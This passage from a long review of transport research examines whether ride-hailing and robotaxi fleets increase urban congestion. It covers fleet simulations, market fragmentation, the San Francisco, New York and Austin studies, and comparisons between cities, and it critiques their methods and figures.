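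Paithankar, Jayashankar and colleagues, again including Kockelman, used a simulator of this kind in *Agent-Based Analysis of Competitive SAV Operations*. Simulated residents of Bloomington choose among nine ways to travel, including driving, walking and the bus, and the waits and travel times the simulator calculates feed back into their choices. Two robotaxi companies serve the city, first with fixed fares and then with fares that change with demand. The paper also cites a simulation of Singapore in which robotaxis took up to 30% of public transport's market share in low-density areas, a shift that could not have appeared if demand had been fixed.

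Variable fares raised the two companies' combined profit by 174%, while ridership fell by about 14% and the fleets' mileage by 17%. Paithankar and colleagues report that the empty share of that mileage dropped from 32% to 25%. The average cannot be 25%, because by their own figures every type of car drove at least 26% of its miles empty under variable fares. Weighting each type by its mileage gives roughly 34% before and 31% after.

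Mileage per ride fell by only about 3%, so most of the reduction in driving came from carrying fewer people. The benefit to the city depends on whether the people who gave up on robotaxis took the bus, stayed at home or drove themselves. Paithankar and colleagues write that variable fares attracted two to four times as much demand, which contradicts the totals in their tables.

### When several fleets divide the market

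Both of Paithankar and colleagues' scenarios have two companies, so they cannot show how much efficiency is lost by dividing trips between companies. *The Price of Fragmentation in Mobility-on-Demand Services* (Séjourné, Samaranayake and Banerjee, 2017) calculates how much extra empty driving results when two companies split the same trips at random.

Suppose 100 people travel from the east side of a city to the west, and 100 travel the other way. A single company needs no empty trips between the two sides, because every car that arrives can take someone back. Suppose instead that each passenger picks one of two companies by tossing a coin. One company might get 54 westbound trips and 47 eastbound, and its rival 46 and 53. The first then has seven cars too many in the west and the second has seven too many in the east, so 14 cars cross the city empty, seven in each direction. If the passengers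 repeated their coin tosses many times, the average would be about 11 empty trips.

If 100 people travel west but only 50 travel east, a single company has to send 50 empty cars back. With two companies, one might carry 54 people west and 23 east, and the other 46 west and 27 east. They would send back 31 and 19 empty cars, which is still 50 in total. Splitting the market adds no empty trips in this case because both companies are short of cars on the same side of the city.

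Séjourné and colleagues proved that one of these two patterns holds in any city where each company has the same market share everywhere. Where the direction of the imbalance is clear, extra empty driving shrinks rapidly toward zero as demand grows. Where large flows balance, it rises with the square root of demand. In the balanced example, four times as many passengers would mean about 23 extra empty trips instead of 11. That is about half as many per passenger, so this kind of fragmentation matters less in a bigger market.

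When companies are strong in different neighborhoods, the extra empty driving grows in direct proportion to demand. In simulations with New York taxi trips from 2016, it reached 10 to 100 times the level found with even shares. With even shares, both milder patterns appeared in the same data, in one case in consecutive hours of the same day.

Drivers who work for two companies at once can remove much of the inefficiency of separate fleets, because they take whichever trip is nearest. Séjourné and colleagues suggest that regulators protect this practice and require companies to keep some of these drivers even after self-driving fleets arrive. Central dispatch removes disagreements among drivers within a fleet, but a robotaxi that belongs to one company cannot switch to another's passengers.

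Their model fixes both total demand and each company's share of it, so it leaves out price wars and the extra cars a company might add to win customers from its rival. Ratti and Santi later took up the same problem with colleagues in Singapore. In the abstract of *The cost of non-coordination in urban on-demand mobility*, Kondor, Bojic and colleagues (2022) acknowledge a tension between having several operators and keeping traffic efficient.

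A fleet can also fail to coordinate with the buses. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) models a robotaxi company and a transit agency that serve the same travelers. Both start from a plan close to the best one for the city as a whole, and each then switches to whatever suits it best. The cost to society rises by 6% to 7% in light traffic and by 34% in heavy traffic. These figures cover only the initial response, in which each operator reacts to the plan and not to the other's change. If the agency instead keeps its historical timetable and the company adapts to it, the cost is more than 50% above the plan's at every level of traffic.

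### What the newest models still hold fixed

Some planning methods still use fixed inputs. In *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?*, Li and Zardini (2026) built a method for choosing which streets a robotaxi company should equip and how large a fleet it needs, and tested it on Manhattan. They note that the problem is simpler than ordinary road planning, which has to predict drivers' routes, because the company chooses the routes of its own cars. But the method takes travel times and passenger numbers as given, so a street does not slow down when the program sends more cars along it. One version allows for errors in these inputs within a set range, which protects a plan against bad estimates but does not show how the fleet itself would change travel times or passenger numbers.

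Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) include two of the missing responses in *A Markovian Traffic Equilibrium Model for Ride-Hailing*. Each car decides whether to accept a ride and which street to take next. Every car on a street slows the others, and every empty car reduces the others' chances of finding a passenger. In the simplest case of their example formula, an empty car's chance of getting a request is 1 − e^(−λ/f), where λ is the number of passengers who appear on the street each hour and f is the number of empty cars that pass in that hour. With ten passengers and ten cars, each car has a 63% chance and about six passengers get a ride. With 40 cars, each car's chance drops to 22% and about nine passengers get a ride. The 30 extra cars serve fewer than three more passengers an hour, and they slow traffic.

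Gao and colleagues then removed parts of their model to see how the results changed. They found that leaving out congestion, or assuming that drivers do not plan ahead, could substantially distort predictions of a policy's effects. Their model still holds the number of passengers fixed, and passengers who find no car leave. The opposite forecasts from the two Texas universities in 2026 are therefore hard to compare without checking which of these responses each one includes.

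## San Francisco's traffic with and without ride-hailing

On a typical weekday in late 2016, Uber and Lyft drivers made about 170,000 trips within San Francisco, roughly 15% of the city's internal vehicle trips. Traffic had slowed sharply since 2010, when ride-hailing barely existed, but the city had also gained about 70,000 residents and more than 150,000 jobs, which would have slowed traffic anyway. *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (Erhardt, Roy and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much of the slowdown came from ride-hailing. Three of its six authors worked at the University of Kentucky and three at the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, which monitors the city's congestion and paid for the study. Roy's doctoral dissertation, *Quantifying the Impact of Transportation Network Companies (TNCs) on Traffic Congestion* (2019), describes the work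 more fully and adds a second estimate.

### Estimating a 2016 without ride-hailing

Uber and Lyft did not publish their trips, so researchers at Northeastern University collected car locations from the two apps' systems. For six weeks in the fall of 2016, they recorded the positions of available cars every five seconds. A car vanished from the data when its driver accepted a ride and reappeared after the drop-off. Erhardt and colleagues counted each disappearance as a trip and assigned it to the quickest route between the points where the car vanished and reappeared.

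This method places the pickup where the driver accepted the request, which may be some blocks from the passenger, so it counts the drive to the passenger as part of the ride. The agency's estimate that 20% of ride-hailing miles in San Francisco were out of service therefore leaves out some empty miles.

Erhardt and colleagues compared road speeds from six weeks in November and December 2010 with speeds from the same season in 2016. The data came from INRIX, a company that sells traffic data gathered from moving vehicles. They used about 1,450 stretches of road, each around three blocks long, and divided the weekday into five periods.

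They also needed to know what traffic would have been like in 2016 without ride-hailing. They used SF-CHAMP, the agency's travel model, which simulates the daily trips of about 7.5 million Bay Area residents from data on homes, jobs, roads and transit. The agency had fitted the model to 2010 conditions. Because the model does not include ride-hailing, running it with the actual population, jobs and streets of 2016 estimates that year's traffic without Uber and Lyft.

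The travel model produces numbers of vehicles, while INRIX reports speeds. To compare them, Erhardt and colleagues ran the volume-delay formula backwards:

V = C((T/T0 − 1)/a)^(1/b)

The formula uses a road's travel times when empty and in traffic to estimate the number of vehicles that would cause the slowdown, called the implied volume. With the standard constants, a road that takes ten minutes when empty and 12.5 minutes in traffic has an implied volume 14% above its capacity. Erhardt and colleagues used the agency's constants, which vary by type of road. Unlike delays, implied volumes can be added together, because ten more cars raise the volume by ten whether the street is quiet or jammed.

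Finally, they ran a regression on changes, comparing each stretch and time of day in 2016 with the same stretch and time in 2010. Any permanent feature of a street, such as a row of busy hotels, drops out of the comparison. In simplified form, they found

change in implied volume = 0.92M + 0.69R + S

M is the change in traffic that the travel model predicts. R is the number of ride-hailing cars on the stretch of road in 2016, with or without passengers, and S is the effect of those cars stopping at the curb. Another term accounts for construction on the Presidio Parkway in 2010.

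### What one more car and one more stop add

The 0.92 coefficient is a check on the travel model. It is close to 1, which means each extra car the model predicts slows the real street by about as much as one car should. When Erhardt and colleagues left ride-hailing out of the regression, the coefficient rose to 1.78, meaning that implied traffic had grown 78% more than new residents, jobs and street layouts could account for.

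The 0.69 is the net number of vehicles that each ride-hailing car adds to a street. For example, if the travel model predicts 1,050 vehicles on a stretch in 2016 and 100 ride-hailing cars also use it, the estimated traffic is equivalent to about 1,119 vehicles, as if the 100 new cars had removed 31 others. The total would be 1,050 if every ride-hailing car had replaced another car, and 1,150 if none had. The standard error is 0.07, so the plausible range is roughly 0.55 to 0.83, well away from both 0 and 1.

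Pooling could have reduced this number, but the location data do not show how many parties a car carried. In surveys elsewhere, 13% to 20% of rides were requested as pooled, and some of those cars never picked up a second party. Erhardt and colleagues contrast this with the Lisbon simulation, which assumes full participation and central dispatch. They accept that such simulations can show what pooling might achieve under effective management, but argue that ride-hailing companies will not achieve it on their own.

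Stopping at the curb also disrupts traffic. A passenger takes about a minute to get in or out, but on major arterials each stop disturbed the curb lane for about 145 seconds, probably because the queue behind the car takes time to clear. The disturbance lasted 79 seconds on minor arterials, and Roy found no significant effect on smaller streets.

Suppose a major arterial can carry 800 cars an hour in each lane, and ride-hailing cars stop there ten times an hour. Those ten stops disturb the curb lane for 1,450 seconds, or 40% of the hour, and slow the street as much as 322 more cars driving through would. Every ride involves two stops, including rides in self-driving cars. In the University of Kentucky's *Uber, Lyft Contributing to Congestion in Major US City*, Erhardt called the rise of ride-hailing "a leading indicator of the transition to autonomous vehicles".

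The split of the effect between moving and stopping ride-hailing cars is less certain than the total. Streets with many ride-hailing cars also have many stops, and when Roy removed either variable, the estimated effect of the other grew. The 0.69 might be somewhat too high and the 145 seconds too low, or the reverse, with little change in their combined effect.

### Five percent more miles and a third more delay

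Erhardt and colleagues then calculated conditions on the studied roads for an average weekday in three cases.

| | 2010 | 2016 without ride-hailing | 2016 with ride-hailing | Difference between the 2016 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles | 4.92 million | 5.28 million | 5.56 million | +5% |
| Vehicle hours | 205,000 | 231,000 | 266,000 | +16% |
| Hours of delay | 65,000 | 79,000 | 105,000 | +33% |
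| Average speed (mph) | 24.0 | 22.9 | 20.9 | −9% |

The regression estimates that delay rose by 62% from 2010 to 2016, compared with 22% in the counterfactual without ride-hailing. Delay calculated directly from the INRIX speeds rose by 69%, so the regression slightly underestimates the increase.

A 5% increase in driving could plausibly cause a 33% increase in delay, since the standard volume-delay formula gives a similar figure. If every road carried 5.3% more cars, each car's delay would rise by about 23%, and total delay, including that of the added cars, would rise by about 29%. Concentrating the extra cars on busy streets increases delay further, and stops at the curb add delay without adding miles.

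Roy's figures by district and hour show this concentration. In the densest part of downtown, delay rose by 127% with ride-hailing and 32% in the counterfactual without it. In the quieter residential districts, it rose by 22% with ride-hailing and 10% without. Between 6:30 in the evening and 3 in the morning, it rose by 106% with ride-hailing and 23% without. The two three-hour rush periods accounted for 26% of ride-hailing miles, and delay in those periods rose by about 50% with ride-hailing and about 20% without. These rush-hour figures count against some researchers' argument that ride-hailing does little to slow traffic because it runs mostly in the evening, when the streets are less crowded.

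The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *TNCs and Congestion* (2018), published before the journal article, attributes 51% of the delay and 47% of the vehicle miles added between 2010 and 2016 to ride-hailing. It also attributes about 25% of all delay in 2016 to ride-hailing. The two delay figures are inconsistent. Ride-hailing caused essentially no delay in 2010, so the delay it caused in 2016 must all be part of the increase. But 51% of the increase is about 20,000 hours, which is 19% or 20% of the 2016 total. The 25% figure matches the journal article, where removing ride-hailing saves 26,000 hours, or 64% of the increase.

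The 51% matches Roy's second estimate. She ran the travel model six times, starting from 2010 and adding new street layouts, residents, jobs, ride-hailing cars and curb stops in turn. She had no record of how riders would otherwise have traveled, so she assumed that ride-hailing drew them from each way of traveling in proportion to its existing share of the same journeys. This implied that 70% of ride-hailing trips put a new vehicle on the road. That is close to the 0.69, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because only the 0.69 includes driving between rides.

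The second estimate also reproduced the slowdown poorly. Modeled delay grew by 26,000 hours, 43% less than the observed increase of 46,000. Roy suggests that the model's volume-delay curves may be too flat, or that part of the gap comes from trips across the city limits, which the location data exclude. The regression avoids much of this problem by working back from observed speeds, so its estimate of about two-thirds deserves more weight than the 51%.

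Both percentages depend on the order in which the causes of delay are counted, because delay grows faster than traffic. For example, if a full road has 90 seconds of delay, and new residents and ride-hailing each add cars equal to 10% of its capacity, the group counted first adds 42 seconds and the other adds 55. The journal article in effect counts ride-hailing last, which is the right order for estimating how much delay would disappear without the service. When Roy used a different order in some of her runs, the shares changed, but ride-hailing remained the largest cause.

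### Deliveries, tourists and other objections

When the agency's report came out, Uber told KQED's *City Analysis* (2018) that the report ignored "the spike in tourism or the growth of freight deliveries". Lyft called the report flawed and pointed to research suggesting that ride-hailing reduces congestion. Li, Hong and Zhang had made that claim after comparing many American cities.

Erhardt and colleagues make a good case that tourism explains little of the added traffic. Visitors made about 4.5% of trips within the city in 2010, and the number of visitors grew by 22% over the period. That growth would add at most 1% to the number of trips beyond what the travel model already includes, and many visitors walk or take transit. Roy traced the 58% growth in visitors given in some reports to a change in 2015, when the published counts began to include business travelers.

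The evidence on deliveries is weaker. The travel model adds trucks as jobs and population grow, but it doesn't account for the shift to online shopping, and nobody had counted the city's delivery vehicles in either year. Roy points out that, according to the police, ride-hailing drivers received more than 75% of citations for blocking lanes in the densest districts, but citations only record who gets caught and don't measure how much deliveries grew. The time of day is better evidence, because ride-hailing's estimated effect is largest in the evening and at night, when few freight trucks are making deliveries.

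They reply more generally that any missing cause would need to have grown on the same streets and at the same hours as ride-hailing. Roy adds that a slowdown spread evenly across the city would end up in the regression's error term. That is doubtful, because the published equation has no term for a change common to all streets. There were no ride-hailing cars anywhere in 2010 and some almost everywhere in 2016, so the estimated effect of ride-hailing could include part of an even slowdown. A general shift in how people drive or shop might therefore have inflated the 0.69 or the 145 seconds. Adding the missing term would be a simple test, and the data files are public.

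Another objection is that the agency fitted the travel model to 2010, a year of recession. Roy ran it for 2012, when Lyft and Uber's cheaper service were just starting, and it predicted 4% more delay than in 2010. She could not compare this with observed speeds, because INRIX told her that the 2012 data no longer existed. In the agency's separate survey of major streets, average speed in the evening rush fell from 16.7 to 16.0 miles per hour between 2009 and 2013, then to 12.2 by 2017. The timing is consistent with ride-hailing being the cause, but also with any other cause that grew quickly after 2013.

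The 22% comes from a simulation, as does every result that depends on it. Erhardt and colleagues used the simulation to estimate the one case they could not observe, 2016 traffic without ride-hailing. They used real 2016 data on population, jobs and streets instead of forecasts, and could compare the simulation's predictions with observed changes on about 1,450 stretches of road. The fleet studies could not be checked this way because they simulated citywide robotaxi fleets that did not yet exist.

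San Francisco is also dense and has extensive public transit, and Erhardt and colleagues do not claim that their result applies to smaller or more spread-out cities. *Estimated TNC Share of VMT in Six US Metropolitan Regions* (Balding, Whinery and colleagues, 2019), a memo that Uber and Lyft paid for, supports this caution. It estimated the companies' combined share of vehicle miles in September 2018. According to KTVU's *San Francisco County hardest hit by congestion from ride-hailing*, the share was as high as 13.4% in San Francisco County, the highest of the six regions' central counties, but only 1% to 3% across whole metropolitan areas.

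The 13.4% is far above the 5% that Erhardt and colleagues found for 2016. Two more years of growth and trips that cross the city limits may each explain part of the difference. Nothing in the companies' own figures suggests that the collected location data exaggerated their presence. Better records have been slow to appear. California's regulator heavily redacted the first company filings it made public, which cover September 2019 to August 2020 (San Francisco County Transportation Authority, 2023).

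### New York's conflicting answers

New York City requires ride-hailing companies to hand over their trip records, which should have made the question easier to answer there. Mayor Bill de Blasio backed a plan to limit the growth of for-hire vehicles to 1%, then set it aside in a compromise with Uber and ordered a study instead. The study cost $2 million, according to Mays (2016) in *City Study Thwarts Pols' Accusation That Uber Causes Traffic Congestion*.

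The City of New York's *For-Hire Vehicle Transportation Study* (2016) reported that average speeds had fallen by nearly 10% in two years, but concluded that ride-hailing "did not drive" the recent slowdown in Manhattan's business district. Officials blamed deliveries, construction and population growth. They reasoned that ride-hailing trips were mostly replacing yellow taxi trips and that total vehicle miles in the district had stayed flat between 2014 and 2015.

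That flat total depends heavily on a travel model. The city's analysts estimated the 2014 and 2015 figures for private cars and trucks by drawing a straight line between the model's figures for 2010 and 2020. They then adjusted the private-car figures for trips that residents said they had switched to ride-hailing. A straight line cannot show whether driving rose or fell in a particular year. Streetsblog New York City's *Inside the City Hall Uber Traffic Study* (2016) criticized the 12-page report for lacking "conclusions supported by evidence".

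City officials calculated that if 11% to 13% of taxi and ride-hailing trips became shared rides, a switch to those rides by fewer than 1% of transit riders would be enough to cancel the benefit to traffic. Their calculation quantified the objection that Cortright made to the MIT simulation a year later.

Bruce Schaller, a former senior city transportation official who had helped prepare the 2016 study, reported different findings a year later in *Unsustainable?*, using trip records and the mileage that inspectors log at mandatory vehicle checks. Ride-hailing ridership had tripled since June 2015 to 500,000 passengers a day, an increase far larger than the fall in yellow taxi rides. In 2016 the companies' cars added 600 million miles of driving citywide. Schaller estimated that they had increased total vehicle miles by 7% since 2013 in Manhattan and the congested parts of Brooklyn and Queens.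 Pooled services had been available since mid-2015, but most passengers still rode alone. Most passengers had switched from transit, walking or cycling, so even shared rides added traffic.

Streetsblog New York City's *It's Settled* (2017) noted that 7% was about the reduction in driving the city had expected from a 2007 proposal to charge drivers for entering Manhattan. Much of the conflict arises because the analyses ended at different dates. City Hall's data ended in June 2015, just as ridership took off, and Schaller himself still says the earlier growth came mostly from former taxi passengers. However, his 7% measures driving, and he did not estimate how much delay there would have been without ride-hailing, so the figure does not measure ride-hailing's share of New York's slowdown.

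New York City agencies later abandoned the 2016 conclusion. In August 2018 the City Council paused new for-hire vehicle licenses for a year and ordered another study. The city's taxi regulator (TLC) and transportation department (DOT) reported that ride-hailing had added tens of thousands of vehicle hours a day to Manhattan south of 96th Street. Drivers spent more than 40% of their working time without a passenger. The agencies said the companies had saturated the market with cars to keep waits short and attract riders. Beojone and Geroliminis found the same incentive in their simulation of Shenzhen.

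By June 2019, New York City was preparing to limit how much ride-hailing cars could cruise without passengers. An official said in Streetsblog New York City's *City to App Cab Giants* (2019) that a company that far exceeded the limits could lose its license.

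## Comparisons between cities, and sudden arrivals and departures of ride-hailing

The San Francisco study had to simulate the city without ride-hailing to estimate its effect on traffic. Other researchers have looked for real places to use for comparison. Uber reached American cities in different years, so cities still without it may show what would have happened in the others had it not arrived. In a few places ride-hailing also disappeared overnight, which let researchers compare the same streets with and without it.

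### How the comparison works, and how it can mislead

Suppose delay rises by 6% in a city in the year after Uber arrives, and by 4% over the same year in similar cities without Uber. The 4% is an estimate of what general causes, such as cheaper gasoline, would have done anyway. The remaining two points are the estimated effect of Uber. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. With many cities and years, they fit a regression of roughly this form:

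log(congestion) = city + year + dU + controls

The city term absorbs anything permanent about a place, such as its bridges, and the year term absorbs anything that affects every city at once. U is 1 when a city has Uber and 0 otherwise. The controls include population and income. A value of 0.02 for d means Uber adds about 2% to congestion.

The method works only if traffic would have changed in the same way in cities with and without Uber had Uber never arrived, and Uber did not choose its cities at random. If it went first to places where jobs were growing fast, traffic there would have worsened anyway, and researchers using the regression would wrongly attribute that change to Uber. Some researchers therefore look for an instrument, meaning something that influenced when Uber arrived but has no other connection with traffic. They then estimate Uber's effect using only the differences in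 arrival dates that the instrument predicts.

A yes-or-no variable also ignores how much people use the service. San Francisco in late 2016 and a town where Uber has just signed up its first dozen drivers both have U = 1.

When use grows over time, this can even reverse the sign of the estimate. Suppose Uber adds nothing to a city's delay in its first year, 1% in its second and 3% more in its third. City A gets Uber at the start of 2012 and city B at the start of 2014, and nothing else changes. During 2014, delay rises by 3% in A and not at all in B. Because B has just gained Uber and A already had it, a comparison that uses A as the control gives an estimate that Uber cut delay by 3%, although it never did in either city. A regression on many cities mixes comparisons like this one with sounder ones, such as comparing A with B in 2012 and 2013, before B had Uber.

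### Less delay after Uber arrived

*An empirical analysis of on-demand ride sharing and traffic congestion* (Li, Hong and Zhang, 2016) used a regression to compare congestion in 87 American urban areas from 2004 to 2014. The data came from the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's Urban Mobility Report, which gives annual figures for each area. After Uber arrived, total hours of delay fell by about 1.2% relative to areas without it, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. Rush-hour travel time relative to the same trip on an empty road fell by about 0.2%, which could easily be chance.

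The team's university presented this as proof in *ASU team first to prove Uber eases traffic congestion* (ASU News, 2016), which put the national savings since 2011 at more than $1 billion and 66 million hours. "It's not just an association," Hong said. But 66 million hours is far less than the nearly 7 billion that American travelers lose to congestion each year, according to the Urban Mobility Report, so even a small error in the comparison between cities could produce a saving of that size.

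The causal claim depends heavily on using the local unemployment rate as an instrument for Uber's arrival. Li and colleagues reasoned that Uber would do well where many people needed work, and that unemployment was unlikely to be related to congestion. But people without jobs don't drive to work, so traffic is lighter where unemployment is high, with or without Uber. The estimated effect of Uber can include this difference. The regression controls for the number of commuters, which removes some of this problem, but the size of the result suggests that much of it remains. With the instrument, Uber's arrival is estimated to cut total delay by more than half, which drivers in American cities in 2014 would have noticed. Unemployment also predicts Uber's arrival only weakly, and a weak instrument can magnify small biases.

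Li and colleagues offered several explanations for their result but had no data to test them. One is that Uber cars carry more people. They cite a San Francisco survey that found 1.8 passengers in such cars and 1.1 in taxis, but this comparison leaves out private cars. Another is that people with access to Uber give up their own cars. Much of the evidence for this concerns car-sharing clubs, whose members rent a car by the hour and drive it themselves, so no driver circulates between rentals. Two further explanations fit Uber better. Its drivers spend less time without passengers than taxi drivers in most cities, and its higher prices at busy times may push some trips out of rush hour. Replacing taxis can only help much where taxis are a large part of traffic, though. Pooling cannot explain the result, because UberPool was only starting its trials in September 2014.

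Erhardt and colleagues argued that this study's averages over whole metropolitan areas may hide the effect of ride-hailing, because the trips cluster downtown, and that its yes-or-no variable ignores the number of rides. Li and colleagues had partly anticipated the second criticism. In a separate test, they replaced the variable with the volume of Google searches for Uber in each area and again found less congestion. Their chart of those searches also shows that the service was still new. Uber reached Phoenix in October 2012, but few people there searched for it until around 2014, the last year of the data.

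The team later stopped giving a single answer for all cities. *An Empirical Analysis of On-demand Ride-sharing and Traffic Congestion*, a 2017 conference version, still reported that congestion fell significantly after Uber's arrival. In *How Do On‐demand Ridesharing Services Affect Traffic Congestion?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2022) described two opposing effects, more efficient use of cars and extra demand. They proposed that the balance between the two depends on how compact a city is.

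### More congestion and fewer transit riders

*Impacts of transportation network companies on urban mobility* (Diao, Kong and Zhao, 2021) used the same basic method and reached the opposite conclusion. It combined monthly congestion data for 44 metropolitan areas from 2012 to 2016 with entry dates for both Uber and Lyft. After the first company arrived, rush-hour travel times rose by 0.9% and the number of congested hours by 4.5%. Transit ridership, measured in 174 areas, fell by 8.9%. Car ownership did not change significantly, except in the ten areas where residents use transit most, where it fell by about 1%.

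The 0.9% is a rise in total travel time, so the percentage rise in delay is larger. If a trip takes ten minutes on an empty road and twelve at rush hour, an extra 0.9% is about six and a half seconds, which lengthens the two-minute delay by about 5%. Diao and colleagues suggest that high prices at the busiest times hold down ridership in the worst traffic, so congestion spreads into more hours instead of becoming much more severe.

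Some effects were larger in areas where ride-hailing had been available longer. Congested hours were about 5% higher in the first year and roughly 20% higher after four years, and the loss of transit riders grew from under 8% to about 16%. The four-year congestion figure comes only from areas that got the service in 2012, so it may partly reflect the kind of city the companies entered first. Rush-hour travel time showed no clear trend.

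To account for the companies choosing which cities to enter, Diao and colleagues used distance to the nearest city with an Uber headquarters or regional office as an instrument. Areas near an office are easier to manage and so likely to get the service sooner, and the distance should not affect traffic in any other way. They concede that Uber may have placed its offices near promising markets. With the instrument, the estimated increase in rush-hour travel time is about 20% instead of 0.6%, which would more than double the delay on the ten-minute trip above. Diao and colleagues infer that the companies preferred less congested cities and that the simpler estimates therefore understate the harm. More likely, the instrument picks up something else, such as faster growth in regions around the big coastal cities.

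Li and colleagues' instrumental estimates were also enormous, but in the opposite direction. Neither set of estimates is much use for judging the size of the real effect, and because their signs conflict, there is little reason to trust either one.

The congestion data also leave out most of the cities where ride-hailing is heaviest, because Diao and colleagues kept only areas that gained the service from 2012 onward. Uber's six office cities were San Francisco, New York, Chicago, Los Angeles, Seattle and Washington. Dropping all six for the instrumental-variable test removed only one area from the congestion sample, so the other five were already missing. The 0.9% estimate therefore comes from places where one would expect a fairly small effect.

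All 44 areas had ride-hailing by the end of 2016, so none could serve as a permanent comparison. If the effect grows with use, the error in the example of cities A and B would bias the estimate downward. The transit records do include areas that never gained ride-hailing. Diao and colleagues compared 2005 with 2016 and found that areas with ride-hailing lost 12% of their transit riders relative to areas without it.

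The transit result conflicts with a study by Hall, Palsson and Price, who used a similar method and found that Uber increased ridership. Diao and colleagues attribute the difference to Hall and his co-authors counting each transit agency once, so that many small agencies could outweigh a few large ones. The same objection applies, less strongly, to counting each metropolitan area once, as Diao and colleagues do. Ames, Iowa, which is on their list of the ten most transit-dependent areas, counts as much as New York.

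Jinhua Zhao, who wrote the paper with Mi Diao and Hui Kong, works in MIT's urban planning department. The mathematical models that the paper cites for the promise of shared rides are the three MIT taxi simulations. In a press release from SMART (2021), MIT's research enterprise in Singapore, Zhao said that such models showed tremendous potential, but that turning it into actual gains was "much more complicated in the real world." The study doesn't test those simulations, since Uber and Lyft never ran the single pooled fleet they describe. It measures the effects of the services the companies did run, and its results don't show which missing feature of the simulated fleet mattered most.

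### When ride-hailing suddenly disappears

Austin, Texas, offers a cleaner test, because Uber and Lyft left on a known day for reasons unrelated to traffic. In December 2015 the city council required fingerprint checks for drivers. The companies sponsored a ballot measure to overturn the rule, lost the vote on May 7, 2016, and stopped operating in Austin two days later. They returned 13 months later, when a state law overrode the city's rule.

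Tarduno (2022), in *Essays in Environmental and Public Economics*, measured travel times with roadside sensors that detect the Bluetooth signals of passing phones and cars. He used 79 stretches of road whose sensors had reported consistently. For each stretch, he subtracted the change in travel time after May 9 in 2015, when both companies operated all year, from the change after the same date in 2016. This removes ordinary seasonal changes, such as the end of the university term.

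Daytime traffic sped up by about 2.3%, or four seconds per mile. The 95% range runs from 6% faster to 1% slower, so this estimate alone cannot rule out that ride-hailing made no difference. Speeds improved most between 11 a.m. and 2 p.m. and hardly changed during the evening rush.

Tarduno also used a method called regression discontinuity to look for a sudden jump in speed on May 9. This gave a larger daytime improvement of 4.5%, which was highly significant in a standard statistical test. He then repeated the calculation for 134 dates when nothing had happened to ride-hailing, and five of them produced a bigger improvement. This suggests about a one in 27 chance of seeing such a large improvement by luck, which is respectable but much weaker evidence than the standard test implies. Axios' *When Uber left Austin* reported a daytime improvement of 3.4%, but the dissertation gives that figure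 for all hours of the day, using regression discontinuity.

Austin was never without ride-hailing. Smaller companies moved in within weeks, and by November, 41% of former Uber and Lyft customers in one survey had used another app for a trip like their last one. The gap between 2016 and 2015 travel times closed by about the seventeenth week, which is consistent with the newcomers replacing the cars that had left. Tarduno adjusted for the replacements in several ways and estimated that a full service slows traffic by at most 7.6%.

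He estimated that the lost time cost Austin's drivers $33 million to $52 million a year, roughly what he estimated the services were worth to riders beyond the fares they paid. He therefore describes ride-hailing as a transfer from other road users to its customers. He also warns that his figures cover only the short run. Some residents had done without a car because they could call an Uber, and if the companies had stayed away, those residents would eventually have bought cars, offsetting some of the improvement in traffic.

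Strikes remove ride-hailing even more abruptly. In *The Impact of Ride-Hailing Services on Congestion*, Agarwal, Mani and Telang (2023) used real-time Google Maps data from three large Indian cities during driver strikes. Travel times fell in all three cities, and the drop was largest where congestion was worst. They note that earlier studies covered only the United States, where most drivers work part time, while most Indian drivers work full time. A full-time driver's car is on the road between rides for much of the day, so a strike would probably clear more traffic in India than in the United States.

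Travel times during a strike probably overstate how much traffic would improve if ride-hailing were removed permanently, because some travelers only postpone their trips. Someone who can't get a ride on Tuesday may go shopping on Thursday instead, and that trip is missing from the strike data although it still takes place. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Traffic sped up during the strikes, but it would have slowed if ride-hailing mainly took private cars off the road, because travelers would have gone back to driving.

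### Where ride-hailing seems to have eased traffic

The most detailed recent evidence of a benefit comes from California's freeways. In *Do Ride-Hailing Services Worsen Freeway Congestion and Air Quality?*, Krishnamurthy and Ngo (2024) used hourly road-sensor readings to compare counties that gained Uber at different times between 2009 and 2017. Weekday congestion fell in the average county, but the improvement came outside rush hour and in less populated counties.

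In their working paper, whose data end in 2015, average weekday delay fell by about 13% and average speed rose by 2.5%. In the five most populated counties, delay rose by about as much as it fell in the average county, and by four times that amount during the evening rush. Krishnamurthy and Ngo found that congestion fell more in counties with heavy transit use, especially those with rail, and suggest that Uber may help people reach the train. They call this evidence suggestive, and it fits poorly with the fall in ridership that Diao and colleagues found.

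The working paper also reports that freeway mileage rose by 8% after Uber's arrival, which casts doubt on the whole comparison. According to the memo that Uber and Lyft paid for, their share of driving across whole metropolitan areas was only 1% to 3% even in 2018, so their cars could not have added 8% to freeway traffic by 2015. The counties that Uber entered were probably changing in other ways, and those changes may have affected delay too. Krishnamurthy and Ngo argue that the timing of entry was unrelated to congestion, but it could still have followed population or income, and their controls for these may not capture everything.

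### Why the estimates differ in size and sign

Some studies report delay, others travel time or speed, which makes their results look more different than they are. The table converts each main estimate into the change in travel time per mile when ride-hailing is present.

| Study | Roads and years | Change in travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy and Ngo | California freeways, weekdays, 2009–2015 | −2.4% |
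| Li and colleagues | 87 US urban areas, rush hour, 2004–2014 | −0.2% |
| Diao and colleagues | 44 US metropolitan areas, rush hour, 2012–2016 | +0.9% |
| Tarduno | 79 stretches of road in Austin, daytime, 2015–2016 | +2.3% |
| Erhardt and colleagues | San Francisco's main roads, weekdays, 2010 and 2016 | +10% |

Some of the variation between studies comes from the size of the area each one averages over. Suppose a central city accounts for 10% of the delay in its metropolitan area, and ride-hailing raises delay there by a third, as in San Francisco. If nothing changes elsewhere, delay in the whole area rises by about 3%, and a strong year for the local economy could easily cause an increase that large. If ride-hailing also reduced delay by 4% in the suburbs, a study of the whole area would report a slight improvement even though delay in the center had risen by a third. The California results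 fit this pattern, with increases in the biggest counties and decreases elsewhere, but Tarduno's results do not, because he found no clear difference between central and outlying roads in Austin.

The type of road measured also matters. Freeway sensors miss the curb lanes blocked by passenger pickups, which accounted for part of the harm in San Francisco. They also miss cars circling downtown for the next request.

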